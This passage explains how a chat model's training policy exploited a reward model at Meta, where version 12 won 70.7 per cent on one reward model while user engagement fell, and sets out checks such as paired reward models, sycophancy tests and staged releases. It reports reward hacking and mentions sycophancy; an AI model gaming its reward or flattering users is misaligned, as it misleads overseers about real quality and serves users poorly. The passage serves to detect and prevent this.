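A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on raters' labels. Meta compares each new version of its social chat model with the previous one by win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's answer higher. It uses one reward model for real users' conversations and another for conversations from internal testing.

Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 per cent on the user-traffic reward model but only 43.7 per cent on the internal one. In a week-long live test, engagement depth, the average use among people who used the product, fell by 2.9 per cent. The previous version had raised it by 18.2 per cent. Engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the product, barely changed (+0.05 per cent). Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce answers that the user-traffic reward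 model couldn't score reliably.

Meta then set a limit of 65 per cent for the win rate, with 60 per cent as the ideal. The next three versions stayed below the limit and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence for an exact limit, since it comes from eight releases after launch, with only one clear failure. Elsewhere in the same account, the researchers describe keeping win rates below 70 per cent.

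The limit is also stricter than it looks. If a developer left the old model unchanged, sampled two answers to each prompt and kept the one with the higher score, the kept answers would have a 67 per cent win rate against single answers from the same model. This is because each of the three answers is equally likely to score highest, and the developer chooses from two of them. A suitable limit will depend on the reward model and on how much the answers vary.

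The disagreement between the two reward models was probably the more useful warning. The internal one gave the new version a win rate of 43.7 per cent, scoring the old version's answers higher on most prompts. That would have been a reason to investigate even without a fixed upper limit. Meta also decided not to use its models of user reactions directly in reinforcement learning. It used two of them, for thumbs-up and continued conversation, only as extra scores when choosing among sampled answers.

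A version that succeeds by these measures may still not have benefited users. People can spend longer with a chatbot because they enjoy it, because they are lonely, or because they need several attempts to get a useful reply. Engagement depth also excludes people who have stopped using the product, so it can rise when occasional users leave. To measure benefit, a developer needs other data, such as whether users still think the advice was good a month later.

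### Checks before the next release

The table sets out a procedure for each round. The developer should fix the exact thresholds before seeing any results.

| Check | Reason to stop and investigate |
|---|---|
| Held-out labels from every round | Accuracy falls clearly on an older round |
| Raters compare the new model with the previous one | They don't prefer the new one, or it loses badly on one kind of prompt |
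| Tests of old skills | A skill falls by more than the agreed amount |
| Two reward models trained on different sources | They disagree about which model is better, or one win rate jumps |
| Sycophancy tests and hands-on use | The score rises, or testers report a problem that nobody can explain |
| Limited release | Complaints rise, or users later regret following the model's advice |

The comparison by raters needs to be larger than many developers might expect. If raters prefer the new model 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 785 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference, with a 5 per cent risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist. If they prefer it 52.5 per cent of the time, it takes about 3,140. Before launch, Meta's raters preferred new versions to their predecessors only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of the time. In live conversations, Meta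 picked at random which model's answer would continue the chat, so that the history favoured neither. It also helps to include a fixed older model, because narrow wins over each previous version don't guarantee a win over the first.

Each skill needs more than one test. Version 7 of Meta's social model scored 3 points below the original Llama model on one coding benchmark (77.4 against 80.5 per cent) but 19 points below it on another (66.6 against 86.0). In mathematics it lost 3 points on an easier test and 17 on a harder one. The developer should also have people read the model's writing, which is how Meta noticed that Llama 2 had become worse at rhyming.

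The two reward models should learn from different raters or from conversations from different sources, so they are less likely to share mistakes. The sycophancy tests should include the kinds of users and situations the feedback came from.

For the limited release, Meta usually ran the new model on 10 per cent of traffic for a week and compared it with another 10 per cent that stayed on the current model. This protects most users from a bad release, but a week is too short to detect growing dependence or regret. The comparison should include at least one measure that was not used as a reward in training.

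If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will fail by chance. A failed test should therefore delay the release while the developer repeats it on new material, and a second failure should stop the release. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release even when the live test looks good, and the developer should keep the previous model ready to redeploy.
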